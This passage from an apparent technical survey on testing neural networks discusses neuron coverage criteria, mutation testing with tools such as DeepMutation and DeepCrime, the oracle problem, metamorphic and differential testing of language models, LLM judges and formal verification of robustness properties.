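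Learned faults rarely depend on a single neuron. Suppose the next layer gives a wrong answer whenever the outputs of A and C add up to more than 0.9. In the table their sums are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so all three tests pass. A fourth test with outputs 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 fails, because A and C add up to 1. But earlier tests had already reached the section that contains each of these values. Neither neuron coverage nor k-multisection coverage would change, so a tester guided by them might discard the only test that exposes the fault. The network that learned to recognise palaces by the sky has this kind of fault, since it gives a wrong answer when a castle and a clear sky, both familiar from training, appear together.

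Testers could instead try to cover combinations of neuron states, but there are too many. If each neuron in a layer of 1,000 is either active or inactive, pairs of neurons have about 2 million possible states and groups of three have about 1.3 billion.

It is also hard to find a neuron that the tests leave unexercised. A statement skipped by a program has no effect on that run, but Yuan and colleagues note that a neuron below the threshold can still affect the prediction. On test 2, neuron A doesn't count as covered, but the next layer still uses its output of 0.2. Usman and colleagues write that "every test exercises almost every neuron". They found that 800 images of the same digit covered 100% of a digit reader's neurons when the threshold was 0.

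A higher threshold leaves more neurons uncovered, but nobody has a principled way to choose the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the coverage of unaltered images on eight networks. Coverage averaged 85.61% with a threshold of 0 and 1.20% with a threshold of 0.75.

### An experiment with high-coverage tests

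Harel-Canada and colleagues wanted to know whether raising neuron coverage exposes more defects. They started with two standard algorithms for making adversarial examples and gave them an additional goal. The extended attack looks for the alteration that minimises

attack loss + size of the alteration + λ × unevenness of the activations in each layer

The attack loss is low when the network gives a wrong answer. A larger λ puts more weight on evening out a layer's activations, which lifts weakly activated neurons above the threshold. The team varied λ, the attack and the targeted layers to produce 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, for six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car. They treated the share of successful attacks in each set as its defect detection rate.

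Across 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, neuron coverage had a strong positive correlation with defect detection in only two and a negative correlation in 33. For one digit-recognition network under one attack, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0 changed the correlation from 0.76 to −0.67. Higher coverage was also associated with less natural images in 44 of the 64 naturalness results.

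The paper concludes that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects, but its figures support only the weaker claim that the two have no consistent relationship. Most of the correlations were weak, and seven of the eight averages across networks were within 0.1 of zero.

The design may also account for some of the negative results. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35% when λ was raised from 0 to 100,000. Adding a second goal to a search usually makes it worse at the first, so coverage itself may not have caused the fall. The experiment is good evidence against maximising neuron coverage when generating tests, but weaker evidence about a set of ordinary inputs that happens to have high coverage.

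One reply is that neuron coverage is too crude and that better criteria would fix the problem. Yuan and colleagues support this with a test on film reviews. They repeatedly shuffled the words in 100 reviews to make a set ten times as large but much less varied. Neuron, k-multisection and boundary coverage were all higher for the shuffled set than for the real one. NLC was higher for the real reviews, at about 1,280 compared with 133 for the shuffled ones.

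That result concerns variety, however, and a more elaborate criterion doesn't necessarily find more errors. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared 200 sets of 1,000 images and found a correlation of −0.54 between sign-sign coverage and the share of adversarial images. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that using coverage criteria to decide which tests to run first was neither effective nor efficient.

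### Coverage in transformer language models

Almost any new input can raise coverage, whether or not the network gets it wrong. Supporters of coverage criteria had often pointed out that coverage rises when testers add adversarial examples, but some of that rise could come simply from adding new inputs. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of new inputs from the effect of adversarial ones in language models built on the transformer, the attention-based design that most current language models use.

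Ren and colleagues' main results cover encoders such as BERT (110 million weights), which read a whole text at once, decoders such as Llama (7 billion), which write one word after another, and T5 (220 million), which combines the two. These models are small and old by current standards. The criteria were neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage, two versions of NLC, and causality-aware coverage. Causality-aware coverage is the share of connections between neurons in a few chosen layers that the tests reveal as causal. They left out sign-sign coverage because it compares every test with every other, or about 25 million ordered pairs for 5,000 tests.

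For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two altered versions. The noisy version had small changes that didn't affect the model's answer, such as "How" becoming "Htow". The adversarial version had similar changes that made the answer wrong, such as "medicine" becoming "medicwne". They added each version to the originals and measured how much coverage rose. The table gives the rise in percentage points, first for noisy texts and then for adversarial texts.

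| Criterion | Decoders | Encoders | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

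Boundary coverage rose by about 20 points with either adversarial texts or harmless noise, and in the encoder-decoder model the noise raised it more. Across all 33 configurations, Ren and colleagues report that adversarial texts raised coverage by an average of 0.32% more than harmless noise did. Their results section also gives 0.28%, and the rounded figures in their table average 0.23 percentage points. By any of these figures, harmless noise raised coverage nearly as much as adversarial texts did.

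The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 configurations, so it is probably real for some criteria, but it is too small to be very useful. The team averaged each neuron's output over all the words in a text, which may have made the difference smaller by hiding an unusual output at a single misspelt word.

A low threshold can make the measure useless. With a threshold of 0.25, the original texts already covered 100% of BERT's neurons, so no further input could raise coverage. With 0.5 they covered 99.9%, and with 0.75 they covered 83%.

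NLC did not support the idea either. Adding adversarial texts lowered it for every model, because inputs close to existing ones can reduce the overall variation. The version that ignores such decreases rose in some cases and fell in others, depending on the order of the texts.

The criteria were much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets built from slight alterations of a small sample of them. A useful criterion should give the highest score to the originals, a lower one to a large altered set, and the lowest to an altered set of the same size as the originals. This held in 26 of 33 configurations. It also held in 18 of 22 when the models translated or summarised texts instead of classifying them. (The paper gives the total as 44 of 56, but its tables contain 55 cases.)

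They also tested whether coverage reflects the balance of classes. Coverage should be lowest for 2,500 texts of one class, higher for 5,000 texts of that class, and highest for 2,500 texts from each of two classes. It followed this order in 30 of 33 configurations. Both differences were fairly easy to detect, though, and a tester who already has labels can count the classes directly.

Finally, the team used coverage to guide a search for adversarial texts. They altered texts at random by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Whenever an altered text raised coverage, they kept it to alter further. Each method produced 10,000 texts.

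| Search | Adversarial texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 | 15.89% |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 | 16.04% |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 | 18.15% |
| Guided by strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 18.01% |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 20.45% |

The combined search therefore gained 4.56 percentage points, which matches the abstract. The introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but no result in the paper corresponds to that figure. The combined search found about 29% more adversarial texts than random changes did. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 texts, which could easily be chance.

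The gain from combining the criteria is more promising, but it has at least two other possible explanations. The guided search altered some texts several times. If the random search altered each text only once, heavier changes could explain part of the difference, and the original labels may no longer have been correct for some of the altered texts. The combined search took about 265 seconds. The paper gives no time for the random search, which might have found as many adversarial texts if it had run longer.

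### What coverage can still be used for

Coverage can help a tester choose varied inputs when labels are expensive. Ren and colleagues suggest using it to select texts for people to label, and their results support using coverage to find varied inputs more than using it to find errors. Testers cannot use accuracy to make this selection because it requires labels, and it may not change with variety. When Usman and colleagues increased the number of digit classes in a test set from one to ten, accuracy stayed between about 96 and 97.5%, while 11 of their 14 coverage measures were highest for the set with all ten classes.

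A low score can also indicate a gap in the tests. The same team examined a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. Its tests reached 62% k-multisection coverage with k = 10, compared with 85 to 99% for the other networks. The team suspects that the simulated test images were not varied enough. An engineer could check this by finding the neurons with the most unvisited sections.

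Boundary coverage can identify individual inputs that are unlike the training data. Usman and colleagues replaced 100 of 1,000 ordinary digit images with adversarial ones. Before the replacement, no more than about one image crossed any given limit of a neuron's training range. Afterwards, an average of about 69 images pushed the same neuron past the same limit. Harmless noise has much the same effect in language models, so crossing a limit is a reason to inspect an input but doesn't prove that the answer is wrong.

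A fixed coverage target is a poor way to decide whether a network is ready for release. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) found that some coverage scores rise with the number of layers while others fall, so a target that suits one network may not suit another. A target can also be too easy to meet. With a threshold of 0.25, 2,500 texts from a single class covered 99.9% of BERT's neurons, even though they left every other class untested.

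## Judging tests by planting faults

Coverage measures how much of a network the tests exercise, but not whether they would detect a fault there. In mutation testing, engineers measure detection directly by planting small faults, running the tests, and counting how many faults the tests detect.

### Mutation testing in software

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward set out the reasoning behind the method in 1978. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change. These copies are called mutants. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's result differs from the original program's.

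mutation score = mutants that the tests kill / all mutants

The fare function halves the price when "age < 12 or age > 65". Two tests with a price of 10, one for age 30 and one for age 8, execute all its statements. The original function returns 10 for the first and 5 for the second.

| Change | Age 30 | Age 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "age < 12" becomes "age <= 12" | 10 | 5 | Survives |
| "age > 65" becomes "age >= 65" | 10 | 5 | Survives |
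| "or" becomes "and" | 10 | 10 | Killed |
| "price / 2" becomes "price * 2" | 10 | 20 | Killed |

Statement coverage is 100%, but the mutation score is 50%. A test at age 70 would kill neither survivor. Only a test at age 65 kills the second mutant, and a tester who writes one has to look up the correct fare in the specification. That fare is half price, which the mutant charges but the original program doesn't, so the tester has found the real fault.

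Some mutants cannot be killed. If ages are whole numbers, changing "age > 65" to "age >= 66" does not change the function's output. Such a mutant lowers the score without indicating a gap in the tests, much as a redundant fault lowers a circuit's fault coverage.

The method rests on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write nearly correct code, so small changes resemble their mistakes. The coupling effect holds that tests that catch all simple faults will also catch more complex ones.

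The second assumption has good support in ordinary software. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites research on Java projects in which mutation scores correlated with the detection of real faults, and work at Google in which tests that killed mutants caught real bugs. The first assumption looks weaker. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites the same researchers' earlier finding that even chains of small changes failed to reproduce most real faults. Mutants can evidently be useful without resembling real mistakes, as long as the same tests catch both.

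### Mutating a network before or after training

*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted the method to networks in two ways. The first is to alter the training data or code and then retrain. The tool can duplicate, mislabel, delete or reorder training examples, add noise to them, or add or remove a layer. The second is to alter a network after training, for example by adding random noise to its weights, silencing a neuron, swapping two neurons or removing a layer. This is much faster because it needs no retraining.

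They used only test inputs that the original network classified correctly, and counted a mutant as killed if it got any of them wrong. A large test set kills almost every mutant under this rule, so they scored classes instead:

mutation score = (classes killed, added up over all mutants) / (number of mutants × number of classes)

A class counts as killed if the mutant misclassifies at least one test from it. Suppose there are two mutants and ten classes, and the tests kill four classes of the first mutant and seven of the second. The score is 11/20, or 55%, although the simpler rule would give 100%.

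The team compared test sets spread evenly over ten classes with sets in which 80% of the inputs came from one class. The even sets had higher mutation scores in every comparison. The score counts classes, so it favours even sets by design, and this result is only weak evidence that it measures how well a test set detects faults. The even sets also produced a higher average error rate on the mutants in all 12 comparisons, which does not follow from the score's definition.

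Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella released a second tool, DeepCrime, in 2021, which makes its changes only before training. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), its 24 kinds of change come from 793 real faults. The changes include mislabelling data, lowering the learning rate, removing an activation function and choosing a different loss function. Ma, Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, state that their changes are not meant to simulate human mistakes.

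### Detection when training is random

Retraining makes it harder to define when a test kills a mutant. Suppose a developer trains the same program twice on the same data, and each network misclassifies 300 of 10,000 test images. If they share 200 of these mistakes, the first network correctly classifies 100 images that the second gets wrong. Under the rule in *DeepMutation*, each of those 100 images would count as killing the second network, although nobody planted a fault in it.

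Jahangirova and Tonella showed in 2020 that deciding from a single run whether a mutant is killed is unreliable for this reason, as Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues report in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026). They instead train the original and the mutant several times each and compare the two sets of accuracies. Suppose the original scores 97.0, 97.2, 96.9, 97.1 and 97.0%. A mutant that scores between 96.0 and 96.4% every time is clearly worse, so the tests kill it. One that scores between 96.8 and 97.2% survives, because ordinary variation could explain the difference.

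DeepCrime works this way. By default, it requires a statistically significant drop in accuracy (p < 0.05) with a non-negligible effect size, according to *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025). DeepCrime also adjusts the score for mutants that are hard to detect on any data. *MuFF* (2025) explains that the score's denominator depends on the training set because mutants should differ most from the original on the data used to train them.

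This rule applies to the test set as a whole, so it can miss changes that cancel out. A mutant that newly misclassifies 50 images and corrects 50 others has the same accuracy as the original, so it survives even though it fails on 50 images that the original classified correctly. Comparing a mutant with a real fault therefore requires measuring their effects on each input.

### Killing probability, coupling and overlap

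Ahmed and colleagues train the original network and the altered one n times each and pair up the runs. An input kills an altered network if the original in the same pair classifies it correctly and the altered network does not. The killing probability is the share of pairs in which this happens:

KP(t) = (pairs in which input t kills the altered network) / n

An input that kills the network in two of five pairs has a killing probability of 0.4. The formula applies equally to a mutant M and to a network with a real fault F. Two measures then compare them over all test inputs:

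coupling = Σ min(KP_M(t), KP_F(t)) / Σ KP_M(t)

overlap = Σ min(KP_M(t), KP_F(t)) / Σ max(KP_M(t), KP_F(t))

Coupling is the extent to which the inputs that kill the mutant also expose the real fault. Overlap also counts what the mutant misses. Take three inputs:

| Input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
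| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Coupling is 1.0/1.4, or 0.71, and overlap is 1.0/2.2, or 0.45. The third input lowers only the overlap, because it exposes the real fault but never kills the mutant.

A nearly harmless mutant can easily have high coupling. If the mutant's probabilities were 0.2, 0 and 0, coupling would be a perfect 1, while overlap would be 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. A severe real fault also raises coupling. If the real fault makes the network fail on half of all inputs in every run, a mutant that fails on random inputs will have a coupling of about 0.5 by chance.

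### A comparison with 86 real faults

Comparing mutants with real faults requires real faults that researchers can run, and these are scarce. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Morovati and others, who could reproduce only 3.48% of the relevant problem reports on GitHub and 2.93% of those on Stack Overflow. Even in curated collections, Jahangirova and others could reproduce only 52% of the faults (*TensorMutation* reports 54% for the same study).

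Ahmed and colleagues started with 221 faults from four public collections and kept 86, excluding, for example, faults that crashed the program or came without test data. Nineteen of the remaining faults were in training data, such as missing values and duplicates, and 67 were in training programs. The program faults came with corrected versions. For each data fault, the team made a corrected version by trying the relevant cleaning methods and keeping the cleaned data set on which a network performed best. They made the mutants from these corrected versions. DeepCrime produced the retrained mutants, with a median of 153 per fault. DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation, altered the trained networks directly, once with its default settings and once with settings that allowed much larger changes. The researchers trained each original, faulty and retrained mutant network five times.

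For each fault, they then checked which group of mutants had the highest median coupling and which had the highest median overlap.

| Mutants | Highest coupling | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 56 faults (65%) | 64 faults (74%) |
| Altered after training, default settings | 9 (10%) | 1 (1%) |
| Altered after training, wider settings | 21 (24%) | 21 (24%) |

The researchers resolved ties in favour of the retrained mutants, which inflates the first row. Ties were probably not rare, since both measures were close to zero for seven of the faults. For one of these faults, the program had only 20 training examples, and every retrained mutant still reached perfect accuracy. However, the retrained mutants' advantage doesn't depend on the ties. A statistical test on the medians for all 86 faults also favoured them on both measures.

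Even so, the mutants resembled the real faults only loosely. Most kinds of retrained mutant had a median coupling above 0.5, but their median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25. A typical mutant therefore fails on many inputs that the real fault doesn't affect, or vice versa. The match was worst for data faults, where overlap stayed below 0.4. DeepCrime also plants one fault at a time, while many of the real programs had several.

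Part of the gap between the two approaches may come from how much damage the mutants do. Overlap cannot exceed the smaller total divided by the larger, which is 1.4/1.8, or 0.78, in the worked example. DeepMutation++ discards mutants whose accuracy falls too far below the original's, so its remaining mutants cannot closely match a severe fault. DeepCrime's mutants can also be too mild. On four of five faults from one collection, the real fault's total was roughly 4 to 120 times the mutants' total.

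An experiment in *TensorMutation* supports this explanation. The researchers trained a second network to predict how a planted fault would change the weights, which avoids retraining for each mutant. They compared its mutants with 12 real faults, using random weight changes of the same size as a control. Median overlap with the real faults was 0.181 for the predicted changes, 0.130 for DeepCrime, 0.117 for the random changes and 0.058 for DeepMutation++. The random changes overlapped with the real faults about as much as DeepCrime's mutants did, although they do not represent any mistake a programmer might make.

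These differences are uncertain because the experiment included only 12 faults. The predicted changes were significantly better than DeepMutation++, but not significantly better than DeepCrime or the random changes. The experiment also tested only simple networks, without the specialised layers used for images or language. The random control is still valuable because, without one, a moderate overlap can look like evidence of realism when it mostly reflects the size of the damage.

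### The cost of retraining

Making mutants by retraining is slow. *TensorMutation* cites a comparison on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, in which DeepMutation++, which alters trained networks, finished in less than 49 minutes. DeepCrime took more than 123 hours, about 150 times as long. The tool described in *MuFF* also alters trained networks, and Ahmed and colleagues report that it made mutants about 61 times as fast as DeepCrime. A single training run of a large language model is already a major expense, so training hundreds of mutants several times each is impractical.

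One way to save time is to make fewer mutants. In *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues looked for settings that often produce mutants that are both realistic and hard to kill. They use overlap with the real fault to measure realism, and define resistance to killing as

resistance = (1 − S) × (1 − C)

S is the mutant's average killing probability over all inputs. C measures how easily the inputs that kill it also kill other mutants. It averages those inputs' killing probabilities over all mutants, giving more weight to the inputs that kill this mutant most often. In the worked example, S is 1.4/3, or 0.47. If the three inputs have average killing probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 over all mutants, C is (1.0 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2)/1.4, or 0.41, and resistance is about 0.31.

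Resistance and realism were largely independent. In one collection, about a quarter of the mutants were above the median on both, as expected by chance. The researchers grouped the settings into 123 families and used 62 of the faults to choose which to keep. They kept the 51 families in which at least a quarter of the mutants were above both medians. When they tested this choice on the other 24 faults, it reduced the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194.

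The typical resistance and realism hardly changed, but discarding mutants at random would probably have had the same result. The better evidence for the method is that the share of mutants above both medians rose from 22.1% to 26.6%. This gain is modest, and the method also reduced the number of such mutants from about 1,090 to about 580, as calculated from these shares.

### Whether the classical assumptions carry over

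In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) question the use of mutation testing on learned models. Ahmed and colleagues cite them for the view that the two classical assumptions do not directly apply to such models, and they link the problem to the randomness of training.

The two assumptions are also hard to apply to neural networks. The first concerns programmers, but no programmer writes a network's weights. The second concerns simple and complex faults, but the size of a change to a training program is a poor guide to the size of its effect. Changing one number, the learning rate, can alter every weight in the network.

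Researchers have partial answers to these objections. Repeated training and statistical comparison deal with the randomness. People write the training code, so the first assumption still makes sense there. According to *TensorMutation*, 54 of the 67 program faults in the realism study included at least one of the mistakes that 11 of DeepCrime's changes imitate. Researchers can also measure the coupling effect instead of assuming it, as Ahmed and colleagues did, although their figures need a random control before they count as strong support.

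These answers work best for faults planted before training. They do less to justify adding noise to the weights of a trained network, since that noise doesn't imitate a mistake anyone would make. Ma, Zhang and colleagues justify it differently. They argue that a good test set includes inputs close to the boundary between two classes, where a slight change in the network changes the answer, and that mutants can be used to check whether a test set includes such inputs. This is a reasonable test of sensitivity, but inputs near a boundary are not necessarily the ones that expose real faults.

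### Physical faults, planted program faults and learned faults

Altering a trained network's weights looks much like simulating a hardware fault, and some of the changes are the same. For example, silencing a neuron has the same effect as a neuron stuck at 0. But the experiments answer different questions, so injected bit flips have to be realistic, while mutants only have to distinguish good tests from poor ones. Many tools therefore discard the most damaging mutants because any test would kill them, but the most damaging faults matter most in a study of hardware faults.

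Neither kind of planted fault is a good substitute for a learned fault. A flipped bit changes a network after training, so it is not part of what the network learned. A fault planted in the training data or code comes closer, because it affects training and can produce a learned fault. But mislabelling photographs at random does not teach a network to tell castles from palaces by the sky. The researchers who planted that fault had to choose the labels according to the weather, and none of DeepCrime's standard changes sets labels this way.

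The rule for killing mutants can also hide gaps in the tests. If neither the training nor the test photographs include a sunlit castle or a palace under cloud, a mutant that classifies by the sky gets them all right, and the tests cannot kill it. DeepCrime excludes mutants classed as impossible to kill, and it would exclude this one because even the training photographs do not expose it. The mutation score would stay the same, although the tests lack the photographs needed to expose the mutant.

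The original network may have the same fault. In the fare function, killing a mutant led the tester to an age at which the original program was wrong. For networks, the usual definitions count an input only if the original classifies it correctly, so if a tester added a photograph of a sunlit castle and the original classified it as a palace, the photograph could not kill any mutant or raise the score. The correct label would still reveal the fault, but someone has to supply it.

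## Deciding whether an output is wrong without a full specification

A hardware test can use the trained network's outputs as its reference, but a search for learned faults cannot. That search needs another oracle, meaning a way to decide whether an output is correct, and finding one is difficult. Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem.

### Why learned functions make the oracle problem harder

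A complete oracle accepts an output for input x if and only if it belongs to S(x), the set of acceptable outputs for x. If x is a request for a railway fare, S(x) contains one number, which anyone can work out from the specification. If x is a photograph of a castle, S(x) contains the word "castle", but nobody has written a rule for getting that word from the pixels. Engineers train networks for tasks like this because they can't write the rule, so they can't write it for an oracle either.

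Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A program may need days to find the factors of a large number, yet a tester can check them with one multiplication. Image recognition has no such easy check, since checking the answer "castle" means recognising a castle. Testers therefore use partial oracles, which are checks that accept some wrong outputs or reject some right ones.

### Human labels

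When no rule gives the correct output, testers usually have a person look at each input and record the answer. People mislabel some inputs, and these errors make up a larger share of apparent failures as networks improve. Suppose people mislabel 30 of 1,000 test images and a network misclassifies 100 others. The network disagrees with the labels on 130 images, and 30 of these are false alarms. A better network that misclassifies only 20 others disagrees with the labels on 50 images, and the same 30 are false alarms. Testers also cannot find a mistake by comparing outputs with labels if the labellers made the same mistake, such as calling a van a bus.

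A single label can cause false alarms even when it is correct. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, asked language models how two people or things in a text were related. The first answer differed from the label in 87% of these tests, partly because several answers can be right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. The data set lists several relations for each text, but the researchers compared the answer with only one, which they picked at random.

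### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, checks whether the outputs for two or more related inputs fit together. A metamorphic relation states that if the inputs have a certain relation, the outputs must have one too:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

A program that squares numbers must give the same result for x and −x. A tester can check this without knowing any squares, but a faulty program that always returns 7 would also pass.

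The choice of relation determines which faults the test can reveal. For example, a faulty fare function might charge passengers aged exactly 65 full price instead of half. Doubling the ticket price should double the fare, and it does at every age, so this relation misses the fault. Another relation requires passengers aged 65 and 70 to pay the same fare. With a ticket price of 10, the function returns 10 at age 65 and 5 at age 70, which reveals a failure but doesn't show which fare is wrong.

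Cho and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 had to decide whether a text about a man playing implied that he was performing. It answered "neutral", meaning that the text neither implied this nor ruled it out. Given a paraphrase, it answered that the text did imply it. The first answer was right, since the man might have been playing at home, but a tester could tell from the contradiction alone that something had gone wrong.

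Metamorphic tests miss mistakes that a network makes on both the original and the altered input. For example, a network that recognises palaces by a clear sky will call a castle under a clear sky a palace, and will still do so after a tester crops the photograph slightly. Replacing the blue sky with cloud would expose the fault, but a tester would probably try this only if they suspected that the network relied on the sky.

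False alarms arise when a relation does not hold for every input. A picture of a castle still shows a castle when turned upside down, and a handwritten 8 is still an 8, but a 6 becomes a 9. A network that changes its answer from 6 to 9 is right, although it violates the relation.

### Half a million tests of language models

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them. They tested three now-old models, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, on four tasks: answering questions about a text, judging whether one statement follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and identifying how two things are related. With 1,000 examples per task, they ran 561,267 tests, each with an original input and one or more altered versions.

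The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%. Rates for individual relations ranged from almost 0 to 80%. One relation with a rate near 0 requires that if A implies B and B implies C, the model must not answer that A contradicts C. This allows two of the three possible answers, so a model can easily satisfy it while being wrong. The relation with the 80% rate requires the answer to reverse when two things in a one-way relationship, such as father and son, are swapped.

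The researchers then checked a sample of 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real failures. (The paper's introduction gives the sample as 937.) They drew equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all violations could differ. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, reports false-positive rates from 0 to 70%, depending on the relation and task.

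Bad alterations were the most common cause of false alarms. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which is too garbled to expect a model to read correctly. Replacing "great" with "superb" preserves the meaning well enough for many questions, but it can reasonably raise a film review's score. The program that compared free-text answers caused other false alarms. It treated two answers as equivalent if another language model gave them a similarity of at least 0.8, and it often failed to match different ways of saying that the answer was unknown.

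Repeating a test does not reliably separate real failures from false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 violated tests nine more times, and 28% failed all ten times. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of real failures recurred in every run, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by bad alterations. These false alarms can recur because each run uses the same badly altered input.

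Labels for the original inputs revealed what the relations missed. The table gives approximate shares of all tests, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

| | Original answer matches the label | Original answer differs from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

In about 37% of tests, the starting answer differed from the label, and the relations flagged only about 27% of those tests. Some of the misses occurred because more than one answer was valid. But the relations flagged an even smaller share, about 21%, on the task of judging whether one statement follows from another, which has three fixed answers that the program could compare exactly.

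The paper presents the 11% in the lower left cell as failures that labels miss. Some of these are false alarms. Many of the others come from testing additional inputs. A label normally still applies after a paraphrase, so a tester who compared the second answer with the label would find the same failure. The advantage of the relations is that they also work on unlabelled text.

### Errors that affect a whole class

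Checking one image at a time can miss a network's tendency to confuse two kinds of object. In *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2020) look for such tendencies without labels. They group images by the class the network predicts and calculate how often each neuron is active for each class. If two classes activate nearly the same neurons, the network may not have learned to tell them apart.

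The method also looks for bias, by comparing the activation pattern of one class with those of two others. If the distances are d₁ and d₂, then

bias = |d₁ − d₂| / (d₁ + d₂)

One network often classified a man holding a baby as a woman. If its pattern for "baby" were 0.2 from "woman" and 0.6 from "man", the bias would be the difference between those distances divided by their sum, 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Equal distances would give a bias of 0. On average across the networks tested, about 73% of the confusion errors and 67% of the bias errors that the method reported were real. The method would probably miss the network that judges buildings by the sky, because clear and cloudy skies should activate quite different neurons.

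### Differential testing

Differential testing gives the same input to several systems that should agree and flags any disagreement. *DeepXplore* searched for images on which similar networks gave different answers. If one network labels a photograph of a sunlit castle a palace and another labels it a castle, at least one is wrong, and a person needs to check only the photographs that cause such disagreements. If both networks learned to judge by the sky, they can make the same mistake, and the test will not detect it.

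When a network is tested by comparing its outputs with another network's, many disagreements may come from the comparison network's errors. Suppose the network under test is wrong on 3% of inputs and the comparison network is wrong on a different 10%. They disagree on 13% of inputs, but fewer than a quarter of those disagreements are failures of the network under test. Questions with several valid answers cause more false alarms, since one network can answer "son" and the other "successor".

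### Language models as judges

A language model can also act as the oracle. It receives a question, an answer and sometimes a reference answer or a list of criteria, and decides whether the answer is acceptable. This is useful for long answers, which rarely match a stored answer word for word.

A judge with a fixed error rate becomes less useful as the tested model improves. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 80 wrong answers and 45 right ones, so 36% of the flagged answers are right. If only 20 are wrong, it flags 16 wrong answers and 49 right ones, so about 75% of the flagged answers are right.

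A judge tends to miss mistakes that it would also make, as well as wrong answers that are fluent and confident. It may reject a right answer that is worded unusually or contains a fact it didn't learn in training. Testers can apply metamorphic relations to the judge too. If the judge picks the first of two answers, and again picks the first after the tester swaps them, its choice depends on the order. A judge that passes this check may still pick the worse answer.

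### Proving a property for every input in a region

Some requirements can be written as mathematics. A common one says that small changes to an input x must not change its label:

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

Such a region contains far too many inputs to test one by one. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region or to find a counterexample, an input in the region that violates it. If the verifier runs out of time, it remains unknown whether the property holds throughout the region.

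The small cat-and-dog network shows both outcomes. Its activation is a = max(0, 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.2), and it outputs "dog" when a is below 1. At the input (2, 1), a is 0.2. If each input can change by up to 0.5, the activation is highest at (2.5, 0.5), where it reaches 0.95, so the output is "dog" throughout the region. If each input can change by up to 0.6, the activation at (2.6, 0.4) is 1.1 and the network outputs "cat", so that point is a counterexample.

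In a larger network, the worst cases for different neurons may be impossible to combine. Take an input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x). The verifier has to prove that p + q stays below 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so adding their separate limits gives 2, which proves nothing. Verifiers have two ways to do better:

- Branching splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, then q is 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, then p is 0 and the sum is again at most 1. This proves the property, but n neurons that could each be active or inactive can produce up to 2^n cases.
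- Linear bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, p is at most (1 + x)/2 and q is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these limits, x cancels and the total is 1, which proves the property without any branching.

The best verifiers combine the two, branching only where the linear bounds are too loose.

Proving that a circuit fault is untestable involves the same kind of search. A logic solver looks for an input on which the healthy and faulty circuits give different outputs, much as the verifier looks for an input in the region that the network labels differently. If no such input exists, the network gives the same label throughout the region, which is the desired result, whereas for a circuit it means that no test can detect the fault. The logic solver also does not have to deal with rounding, because circuit inputs are strings of 0s and 1s.

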